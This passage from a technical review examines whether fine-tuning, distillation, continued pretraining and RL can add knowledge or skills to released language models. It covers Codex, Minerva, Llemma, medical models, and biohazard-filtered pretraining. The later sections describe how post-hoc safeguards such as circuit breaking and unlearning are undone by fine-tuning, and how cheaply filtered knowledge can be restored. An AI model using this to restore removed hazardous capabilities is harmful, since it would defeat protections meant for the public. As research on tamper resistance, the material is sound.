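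DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, appears to be a counterexample. It scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, about three times GPT-4o's score, though GPT-4o is a far larger OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length. But the student started from a base model that specialised in mathematics, and it was trained on 800,000 examples. Outside mathematics it did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 33.8% against 49.9% on the science questions and 16.9% against 32.9% on programming. Long reasoning can make up for a lack of size when a problem gives all the necessary information and the student has learned the methods, but it helps less when the answer depends on facts it never learned.

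Among the larger students, performance did not depend on size alone. Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better on AIME 2024 than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has more than twice as many parameters, and slightly worse on the science questions. Because the students learned from the same samples, their remaining differences came largely from the starting models.

### Skills and facts

In ordinary distillation, the student trains only on the teacher's text, so it never learns what to do after its own mistakes. Many developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token at each position. Training then shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

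Studies disagree about whether on-policy distillation extends what a student model can do. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, cite the Qwen3 technical report, in which on-policy distillation raised pass@64 on mathematics while RL from the same starting point left it unchanged. They also cite work in which the original models caught up with their distilled versions when both had enough attempts, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found in their RL experiments.

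Tang and Yang built a task that separates facts from skills, to see what passes from teacher to student. A "fact" is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. Since the entries follow no rule, a model can only memorise them. A "skill" is the ability to combine lookups from these tables in the right order. The lookups can form a chain, where each step uses the result of the step before, or a tree, where the model has to work out two or more branches separately, remember the results and then combine them.

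Tang and Yang fine-tuned four small models on 20 tables and on chains. These students had learned the 20 tables but failed on trees and on five tables outside their training data. Tang and Yang then trained some copies of the students on the five missing tables and others on trees, and used each copy as a teacher for on-policy distillation.

The students picked up the skill but mostly not the facts. Students of the tree teachers solved 79% of problems on tree shapes that had not appeared in training, compared with less than 1% for a control group. Students of the fact teachers answered only 13% of questions about the missing tables. Giving them 32 attempts raised this to 16%, so the low score was not just a failure to recall facts they had learned.

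The reason lies in how the student measures its distance from the teacher. Write P for the student's probabilities and T for the teacher's. On-policy distillation usually minimises the "reverse" divergence:

KL(P, T) = sum over all tokens of P × log(P / T)

Each token counts in proportion to the probability that the student gives it. The "forward" divergence swaps the two, so that each token counts in proportion to the teacher's probability:

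KL(T, P) = sum over all tokens of T × log(T / P)

Suppose the teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it one in a million, because the student is almost certain of a wrong digit. Under the forward measure, training pushes the correct digit's probability up about as hard as it can. Under the reverse measure, the push is tens of thousands of times weaker, because it shrinks with the probability the student gives that digit. The student therefore gets little help with anything it would almost never produce, and a similar problem limits RL.

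When Tang and Yang switched to the forward measure, accuracy on the missing facts rose from 11% to 54% for one student and from 33% to 94% for another. Training the student on its own text instead of the teacher's made little difference, although it did help for trees.

The paper's title is therefore too broad. The failure to pass on facts is specific to one common recipe, and an outsider who wants to add facts can choose another. Training on text the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek did with R1's samples, uses a form of the forward measure. The finding that fine-tuning on news events taught Llama-3-8B new facts also suggests that fine-tuning can add them.

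Tang and Yang also tried the common recipe on real questions, with Qwen3-4B as the student. One teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about events of 2026 and got 85% of them right, but its student went from 11.3% to 9.6%. Another teacher had trained on competition mathematics, and its student improved from 17.4% to 23.9%. The pattern matches the artificial task, but the mathematics gain was only 13 problems out of 201, and the news teacher's student solved four more of them than before without any help in mathematics. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when distillation takes place earlier, during midtraining.

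Tang and Yang describe the tree skill as a better way of organising knowledge the student already had, which sounds like surfacing. A developer worried about misuse should still count it as an added capability, because many dangerous tasks may also consist of steps that a model can already perform but has not learned to combine.

### Ceilings and the date of the teacher

Qwen2.5-32B came out in September 2024, and its official fine-tuned version scored 16.5% on AIME 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1 and fine-tuned the same pretrained weights on R1's outputs, and the resulting model scored 72.6%. A careful test at release might have found more than 16.5%, perhaps as much as the 47.0% that DeepSeek later got from RL, but it could not have used R1 as a teacher because R1 was not yet public.

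The s1 project gives a smaller example, in which mainly the source of the reasoning changed. The first version learned from reasoning written by Google's Gemini. For the second, s1.1, the team kept the same 1,000 questions but took the reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. According to figures published by simplescaling, the project's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, both versions scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. On the first AIME paper of 2025, the score rose from 26.7% to 60.0% with no extra training examples. That paper has only 15 problems, so the rise amounts to five more correct answers, and its exact size doesn't mean much.

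The teacher also limits the student, since a student that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to go far beyond it. DeepSeek's best distilled models scored below R1 on every test in the table. A better teacher or RL on the student after distillation could raise this limit. DeepSeek left out that RL step but expected it to improve the results substantially.

A developer that measures how far fine-tuning can take its model should therefore record which teacher it used and expect the result to go out of date. A company about to release an open model often has a stronger private one, which it can use as the teacher in its own tests. If open models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, as the International AI Safety Report estimated in 2025, the company's score with its private teacher is a rough forecast of what outsiders could reach a year later with a public one.

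## Codex, Minerva and Llemma: continued training in one domain

Unlike distillation, which depends on a stronger model to write the examples, continued pretraining needs only existing text, such as code repositories or research papers. Between 2021 and 2023, three research teams tried it on code and mathematics, using tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and all three saw large gains. Later attempts in medicine mostly failed, and the reasons for the difference help explain when pretraining limits a model.

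### Three models and their scores

OpenAI's Codex began as a set of models from the GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories and kept 159 gigabytes after removing files that looked machine-generated. To test the resulting models, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, by hand, because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. The model is given the name and description of a function and has to write code that passes a set of tests.

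Google's Minerva began as PaLM, a general language model in three sizes. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens, about half from scientific papers and half from web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas when they removed the web pages' formatting code. Another 5% of the training mix was general text from PaLM's pretraining. Their main test was MATH, a collection of school competition problems.

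Codex and Minerva came from the companies that owned their base models. For *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), mostly from universities and non-profit groups, started from Code Llama, whose weights Meta had published. Meta had made Code Llama by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens of code. The Llemma team added a 55-billion-token collection of papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. Depending on the model's size, training covered the collection more than once or only in part.

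| Model | Starting model | Tokens of further training | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B | GPT 12B | 100 billion | HumanEval | 0 | 28.8 |
| Minerva 8B | PaLM 8B | 164 billion | MATH | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| Minerva 62B | PaLM 62B | 109 billion | MATH | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Minerva 540B | PaLM 540B | 26 billion | MATH | 8.8 | 33.6 |
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | 200 billion | MATH | 4.5 | 18.0 |
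| Llemma 34B | Code Llama 34B | 50 billion | MATH | 12.2 | 25.0 |

These scores are now out of date. Even DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, later scored 83.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, and HumanEval is too easy to separate today's leading models. The before-and-after changes are still informative because, in each row, the starting weights are known and the only change to them was continued training in one domain.

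On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which has more than 60 times as many parameters. Training on relevant text can therefore make up for a large difference in size. But on GSM8K's school arithmetic, Minerva 8B scored 16.2% and PaLM 540B scored 56.5%. The largest Minerva beat PaLM 540B by only 2.3 points on GSM8K, though its MATH score was almost four times as high. GSM8K problems need hardly any notation or theory, and PaLM 540B had evidently learned to solve many of them from general text. The largest Minerva's further training also covered less than one pass through the new data, which may account for some of the difference.

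The Llemma project allows a comparison between further training on code and on mathematics. Llama 2 7B scored 3.2% on MATH and 11.8% on GSM8K. After 500 billion tokens of code, the scores were 4.5% and 10.5%. Another 200 billion tokens of mathematics raised them to 18.0% and 36.4%. The code training had almost no effect on the mathematics scores, though it used more than twice as many tokens.

Llemma also shows that a model can improve after its release. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics chips, which would cost $46,000 at a rental price of two dollars an hour. Many organisations could afford that. For that sum, people outside Meta quadrupled a released model's score on a standard test, without a stronger model to learn from.

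### What pretraining contributed to Codex

Chen and colleagues found that Codex models that started from GPT learned faster than models that started from random weights, but performed no better in the end. This surprised them, because they had expected GPT's extensive training on English to help with HumanEval's English problem descriptions. They suggested that the Python dataset was so large that starting from GPT no longer made a difference.

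A few months earlier, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, had worked out a way to measure such a head start. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of Python, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they asked how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this quantity the effective data transferred, and found that it follows a simple formula:

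D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Because α is far below 1, the value of pretraining grows much more slowly than the fine-tuning data. When the data grows a hundredfold, that value only slightly more than doubles.

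Codex itself makes a good worked example. Its 159 gigabytes hold roughly 159 billion characters, and its largest version has 12 billion parameters:

D_T ≈ 19,000 × (1.59 × 10¹¹)^0.18 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰)^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 104 × 6,760 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰

Pretraining on English would therefore have helped the model as much as training on about 13 billion characters of Python. The next table compares this figure with the formula's result for the same model with less data.

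| Python for fine-tuning (characters) | Value of pretraining (characters of Python) | Value as a multiple of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.5 billion | 160 |
| 1.6 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.6 |
| 159 billion | 13 billion | 0.08 |

With 16 million characters of Python, nearly all the benefit comes from pretraining. With the full Codex dataset, pretraining is worth about as much as 8% more Python, which is too little to expect a clear difference in a test score. The last row is only approximate because it applies the formula outside the range it was fitted to. Hernandez and colleagues used smaller models, and fitted only cases where the model had at most a tenth of the data it could use. Beyond that range, they found that the formula no longer fit well and that pretraining was worth less than it predicts. That would strengthen the explanation for what Chen and colleagues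 saw.

In the range where the formula holds, pretraining seems to extend what fine-tuning can add rather than cap it. When Hernandez and colleagues kept the amount of Python small and fixed, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew larger because they had too little data, while pretrained models kept improving. By the fitted exponents, making a model 10 times larger helps about as much as collecting 100 times more Python.

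With plentiful data, though, some pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", suggesting that pretraining can harden the weights so that they no longer adapt well. It appeared in their small models, of around a million parameters, and persisted even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could use. This is the closest result in the literature on these models to pretraining itself imposing a ceiling, since the same network would have done better without pretraining.

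It is a weak basis for expecting such a ceiling in a modern model. The training settings had been chosen for learning English from scratch, and Hernandez and colleagues say that better settings might have cured the problem and that large models might behave differently. Codex 12B was a thousand or more times larger than the models that suffered, and Chen and colleagues reported no benefit from pretraining but no harm either. (Whether very long pretraining makes large models harder to fine-tune is a separate matter.)

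A later proposal leaves ossification out altogether. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers a formula for the model's prediction error on the new task:

error = (G + A × p^(−α)) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants. More pretraining always helps because it shrinks the second term in the bracket. But as f grows, everything before the E shrinks towards zero, so the error approaches E regardless of the amount of pretraining. If a model followed this formula, its pretraining would not cap its performance given unlimited fine-tuning data. The formula also makes pretraining worth a fixed multiple of the fine-tuning data, whereas in the formula from Hernandez and colleagues the multiple falls as the data grows. Over the wide range in the table, the two formulas would give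 very different forecasts.

The Codex result doesn't hold for every large dataset. Hassid and colleagues found that pretrained models stayed ahead of randomly initialised ones even after training on millions of worked answers. Their data consisted entirely of solutions to one kind of problem. GitHub is broader, and much of its Python comes with English comments and documentation, so a model trained on it from scratch can learn a fair amount of the relevant English.

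### Did the models learn something new?

Codex gives the strongest evidence that continued training can teach a model new abilities. GPT models of up to about 3 billion parameters solved almost none of the HumanEval problems even with 100 attempts at each. Codex 2.5B solved 59.5% with 100 attempts, and the 12-billion-parameter version solved 72.3%. By the reasoning of Yue and colleagues, those GPT models were almost useless as starting points for RL, yet continued pretraining taught them to solve many of the same problems.

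GPT may have had more programming ability than its score of zero suggests. The prompt contained no worked examples, and OpenAI's researchers had noticed earlier that GPT-3 could write simple programs from a description, although nobody had set out to teach it to. Its training text probably included some Python from ordinary web pages. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether stray Python in their own English text explained their models' initial ability. They added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about the amount that would have explained that ability. If the text had already contained that much, the addition would have doubled the models' effective experience of Python. That experience rose 4.5 times instead, so most of the initial ability must have come from the English.

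GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two models from outside OpenAI, were pretrained on a public text dataset that was 8% GitHub code. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.6% of HumanEval problems in one attempt and 27.7% when given 100 attempts. Similar models could barely program unless they had been trained on code, either during pretraining or afterwards. Codex 300M, a twentieth of GPT-J's size, did slightly better than GPT-J, presumably because it was trained on much more Python.

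Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Codex on tens of thousands of self-contained functions, similar to those in HumanEval, to make Codex-S. Averaged across model sizes, Codex-S outscored Codex by 6.5 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by 15.1 with 100. At 12 billion parameters, it solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. RL usually improves first-attempt results more than results over many attempts.

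The question is harder to settle for Minerva, because PaLM could already do some mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues list both of Minerva's new data sources as absent from PaLM's pretraining. In an appendix, they also report fine-tuning PaLM 8B directly on the MATH training problems and their solutions. If PaLM had known the mathematics and lacked only practice in using it, these several thousand worked examples should have brought out that knowledge. Its score rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, still far below Minerva 8B's 14.1%. The same fine-tuning did not help Minerva 8B, which then scored 13.4% at best.

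In *LIMO*, by contrast, about 800 solutions were enough to greatly raise a Qwen model's score on a harder competition. The most likely reason is that Qwen's earlier training, unlike PaLM's, had covered the mathematics. But the style of the examples matters too, since the same Qwen model got worse after training on NuminaMath. PaLM 8B might have done better with long, exploratory solutions like those reasoning models now write than with MATH's brief official ones.

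Lewkowycz and colleagues tested whether Minerva had simply memorised the answers. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved with the most confidence, searched the mathematical web pages for similar passages, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained any of the problems. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model could solve, and its accuracy did not clearly fall. When they excluded every answer that resembled the official solution, the score did not drop much. Each check is small, but together they make wholesale memorisation unlikely. They don't show whether Minerva learned its methods from the new text or already had them.

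The Llemma team found more overlap between its training data and the test. About 7% of MATH's test problems shared a run of 30 tokens or more with a document in the training data. The team read 100 of these matches, and 50 included a solution with the right answer. Yet the overlap seems to have helped very little. Among the hardest problems, Llemma 34B solved 6.1% of those with a match and 6.4% of those without one.

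Some of Llemma's improvement looks like elicitation. Code Llama 7B scored 9.4% on a set of multiple-choice SAT questions, where random guessing would score 25%. Azerbayev and colleagues attribute this largely to the model failing to finish with a valid answer. Part of Llemma's gain, to 53.1% on the same questions, therefore came from learning to give one.

Llemma's lead over Code Llama on MATH shrank when Azerbayev and colleagues let the models write and run Python as they worked. Code Llama 7B went from 4.5% to 17.2% and Llemma 7B from 18.0% to 21.5%, which cut the lead from 13.5 points to 4.3. For the 34-billion-parameter models, the lead fell from 12.8 points to 3.6. Code Llama could evidently already turn many problems into a short program, and its main weakness was in carrying out the algebra and arithmetic in prose. Llemma's extra training taught it to do more of that work itself. For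 someone using the model with ordinary software, most of that gain was already available before the training began.

The published results don't include how many MATH problems the base models, PaLM and Code Llama, could solve in hundreds of attempts. Azerbayev and colleagues sampled Llemma up to 256 times per problem but lacked the computing power to do the same for Code Llama. Minerva 62B solved 27.6% of the problems in one attempt and 84.5% in 256. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected some of its rare successes, found that about 30% had reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and put the corrected figure above 68%. If PaLM 62B could also have reached 68% in 256 attempts, Minerva's training would have mostly drawn out ability that PaLM already had. That seems improbable for a model that solved 4.4% at the first attempt, but Yue and colleagues found that base models made up very large gaps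 with enough attempts.

On GSM8K, the largest base model, PaLM 540B, scored 74.4% when its most common answer across 40 attempts at each question was counted. Minerva 540B scored 78.5% under the same procedure. Continued pretraining added little here to what the base model could already do with repeated sampling, as one would expect for problems that general text had covered.

The gap between Minerva 62B's success rate with one attempt and with 256 also matters for training in stages. After continued pretraining, the model could solve many problems that it usually got wrong, and RL works best in that situation. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that further next-token prediction before RL helps.

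### Why medical training mostly failed

After Minerva, the same method looked promising for any field with a large literature. Several groups further trained open models such as Llama and Mistral on medical text, mostly from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and reported better scores on medical examinations. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven of these medical language models with the exact models they were trained from, giving each model three worked examples per question. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, with no significant difference in the other 49.8%.

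They reached a different result from the earlier studies because they treated both models alike. A language model's score can depend heavily on the prompt's layout and examples, and the best combination for one model is seldom the best for another. For each model and test, they tried up to 110 combinations and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. They also counted a difference as real only if it was larger than chance could easily produce.

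To see how much this mattered, they repeated the comparison without worked examples in two ways, using the same model weights. With fair prompts and a statistical test, the medical models won 9.4% of the time. When the researchers chose the prompt to suit the medical model alone and counted any lead as a win, the medical models won 70.5% of the time. The before-and-after scores for Codex, Minerva and Llemma come from studies without these precautions, so they probably overstate the effect of training somewhat. But Minerva, Llemma and their base models all had worked examples in the prompt, and a better prompt alone is very unlikely to raise PaLM 540B from 8.8% to 33.6%.

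Many of the medical models' losses seem to come from how they stated their answers rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. In the main comparison, the models wrote their answers freely, and an ambiguous reply counted as wrong. When Jeong and colleagues restricted each model to the answer letters, the share of losses fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while the share of wins barely changed, at 11.2%. Further training had apparently made some models worse at stating an answer. This had hidden some improvement in Meditron, a pair of models trained on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines, but most of the medical models had improved little.

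*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up with ten medical language models, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers added questions about real clinical notes, which are written quite differently from journal articles. On these questions, with three worked examples, the medical models were significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and worse in 56.7%. The researchers also tested whether medical training gives a model a better starting point for fine-tuning on a specific task. After such fine-tuning, the medical models led by an average of 1.6% on questions of medical knowledge and showed no consistent advantage on clinical notes.

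The most plausible reason is that the base models had already been trained on the material. Almost all the medical projects relied on PubMed, and public collections that developers often use for pretraining already include PubMed articles. Meta and Mistral have not published their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot confirm this for Llama or Mistral. Prior training on the same material would explain why the results differ so much from those of Minerva and Codex, because Minerva's mathematical text was new to PaLM and the GPT models had been trained on little code. It would also explain why, in a ranking the follow-up mentions, the general model Llama-3-8B placed above the older medical model Meditron-70B on medical examinations. BioMistral-7B, the only medical model that consistently beat its base, started from a model that did poorly on these tests.

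On this account, the success of continued training depends less on the subject than on how much of the training text is new to the model, and on whether the test requires what that text contains. Checking this on current models would require an open record of their pretraining data, which the medical studies did not have.

Since 2023, developers have also done much of this training themselves. Olmo 3's midtraining, for example, already includes a lot of mathematics and code. An outsider who repeated the Llemma recipe on such a model would mostly be training it on more of the same kind of text. Gains as large as those of 2022 would require text that the developer never had, such as a company's private records, or text that it had deliberately left out.

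## Filtered pretraining data: can missing knowledge be put back?

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about what pretraining data contains by filtering it themselves. They trained several models from scratch on the same collection of text, but removed documents related to biological hazards before training some of them. If a filtered model does worse than the unfiltered one on that subject and equally well on others, the missing text is almost certainly the reason. Fine-tuning both models on the subject then shows how hard the gap is to close.

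### A gap made on purpose

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 specialist words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weak filter did the same in that stage, but for the last 50 billion tokens, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. To reach 550 billion tokens, the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

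To test the models' knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team left out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model doesn't see the options, and the researchers check which of the four answers it gives the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% there too.

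| Model | Hazard questions, multiple choice (%) | Hazard questions, options hidden (%) | General tests, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering barely reduced general ability, but it lowered scores on the hazard questions to about the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden. The filtered models still beat chance on multiple choice, perhaps because ordinary biology and test-taking habits were enough to rule out some options. To check that the filtered model wasn't simply less used to such questions, the researchers trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained only 2 points on the hazard questions.

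However, the unfiltered model scored only 18 points above guessing on multiple-choice questions, so the experiment shows what happens when a small model is missing a small amount of knowledge. Filtering would remove far more knowledge from a leading model.

### Three hundred million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the missing subjects. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

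Fine-tuning on unrelated text separated the two kinds of model even more clearly. Circuit breaking, one of the later safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid it but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a method that suppresses harmful knowledge after pretraining. Training on a few hundred general-purpose examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour. Suppressed knowledge can return after training on almost anything, while a filtered model should learn what it is missing only from text that contains it.

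In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment doesn't establish such a ceiling, because the fine-tuning text came to only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion pretraining tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, they held about 42 billion tokens, so the fine-tuning text was less than 1% of that volume, although much of what the filter removed was harmless. The smaller Llemma model trained on 200 billion tokens of mathematics, about 650 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

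The paper is more cautious than the announcement. In it, O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to fine-tune a model could continue for a few thousand more steps at little extra cost. They expect good text to be harder to get than the extra training. Their 305 million tokens already included a second pass through the same 24,453 papers, and the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. Collecting truly dangerous material might take even more expertise, but how much of that material a model would need is an open question.

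*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the same models and argues that missing information may not be the only reason the filtered ones recovered more slowly, because recovery speed also depends on technical features of the weights.

Even without further training, the filtered models did well on questions about the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt. The models lacked only the facts, and could still find an answer in a scientific abstract. The researchers point out that the model adds little in such cases, because a person who can look up the passage could often read it without help.

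### Why facts behave differently from skills

A model that never came across a person's birthday can't work it out, because it doesn't follow from anything else. Practice on some sums, however, helps with others, and a model that adds badly will still get some right by chance, which gives RL something to reward. But a single sentence can't supply the ability to do long calculations reliably, as it can a birthday.

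In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, simple factual questions 170 times each and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts until it answered every training question correctly. It still scored just 3.2% on other unknown facts, so learning some missing facts had taught it almost nothing about others.

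O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests. When other teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data, their models sometimes became easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, while a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

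Many subjects involve both facts and skills. A model given the missing facts of a field may still be unable to plan an experiment, and WMDP-Bio doesn't test that ability.

### New facts are slow to learn and can do damage

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how fast a model learns new facts by training it on a mix of known and unknown facts and testing it on separate questions. Its test score peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the examples. Fine-tuning could therefore add every fact in the set, though answering a question it has trained on shows only a weak form of knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues' work on news events is better evidence that fine-tuning can add knowledge, because their model could use new facts in questions it hadn't trained on.

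The cost appeared elsewhere. When the model trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula predicted most of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

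K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. For such a set, accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. Two results support this. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, and when the researchers replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% however long the training lasted. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a further finding that newly learned names become more likely as answers even where they are irrelevant.

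This evidence comes from one model and short factual questions. It suggests that fine-tuning a released model on many new facts may make it less reliable on what it already knew. That is a nuisance for an honest user and possibly for a dishonest one, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning the new facts.

### Facts that a model has but can't use

A model may be unable to answer questions about a document even if the document was in its pretraining data. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this with 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and city of work. They pretrained small models on biographies of all the people, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of them. They then tested the models on questions about the other half, whose biographies had appeared only in pretraining.

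When each person had one biography, the model could complete the biography's sentences almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. With only one biography per person, using a larger model and showing it each biography 1,350 times did not fix the low accuracy.

Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to where the model stored each fact. When each person had one fixed biography, the model could predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, so it never had to connect the employer with the name, which is all a question gives. A simple classifier trained to read the employer from the model's internal activity early in the biography was right about 2% of the time. For models trained on five varied biographies per person, a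 similar classifier was right nearly every time. Birth dates were the exception in the fixed biographies. They came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of those questions correctly. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial to real knowledge.

The model had the facts in its weights, but fine-tuning on tens of thousands of answers about other people didn't enable it to recall them. Pretraining had set a very low ceiling for that kind of fine-tuning, but the ceiling depended on the method. Anyone who had the biographies could reword them and train the model on the new versions, which would be a form of teaching. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed half of the questions into pretraining, the model reached 86.6% on the rest, even with one biography per person.

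The result suggests that a hazardous document that slips through once may leave little knowledge a user can extract, so a filter may not have to catch everything. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that including differently worded biographies of some people in the training data made it much easier to extract facts about people who had only one biography. Real pretraining data covers many subjects in varied wording, so stray documents could leave more extractable knowledge than the simplest version of the experiment suggests.

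### RL can recover buried facts

After ordinary pretraining, a model recalls many facts correctly only occasionally. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used RL to improve recall of such facts. They took three fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, told them to answer without reasoning first, and rewarded correct answers. They also removed any test question about a fact in the training set, so the models couldn't improve by learning the answers.

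On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the other two models gained 13 and 14 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training data left Llama slightly worse than before. The researchers report an average relative gain of about 27% from RL across the tests and models.

Yang and colleagues then took the questions each model got wrong before RL and counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 pre-RL samples. If it had appeared 9 to 16 times, the trained model got the question right about 52% of the time. If it had appeared at least 65 times, the figure was about 84%. Even when it had never appeared, the trained model got 6% to 13% of the questions right.

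That last group doesn't show that RL created knowledge, because 128 samples can easily miss an answer that the model gives only rarely. Some of the repaired answers may also have been better guesses. The pass@k curves fit the same explanation. After RL, one or two attempts did as well as 16 or 32 before it, but the gap between the model's scores before and after RL narrowed substantially as the number of attempts approached 256, so the model could already produce most of what RL made easy to recall, given enough attempts.

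The three models mostly lacked the facts needed for SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, and began at 4% to 5%. RL improved none of them by as much as a percentage point and made two slightly worse. A model trained on perfectly filtered data would be in a similar position, because it would give no correct answers for RL to reward. But a developer can't conclude from wrong answers alone that its filter worked, since the model may have learned the facts but rarely produce them. To check, the developer would have to sample the model many times, and preferably try RL as well.

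### Larger models and other kinds of data

Filtering seems to damage a model's knowledge more as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the filtered data would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to match an unfiltered model on medical text. This figure doesn't apply to someone who can train the model on medical text.

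*DETER* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning it takes to restore missing medical knowledge, by counting the tokens of PubMed articles a model needs before it predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The paper's own method actively suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. It takes substantially more fine-tuning to undo than either document or token filtering, with little change in general performance, and its advantage over token filtering widened sharply in a model with 521 million parameters. Pretraining can therefore make a subject harder to teach a model than if the subject had only been left out of the training data. AE Studio, an AI company, worked with Anthropic on another approach, in which developers remove separate modules of knowledge before release. The company claims (2026) that its models also withstood attempts to train the knowledge back in.

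Filtering failed most seriously in protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of human language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed virus proteins from the pretraining data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. As with medicine, larger models lost more performance, while results on other proteins stayed about the same. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing time. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a reason it is safe to release weights.

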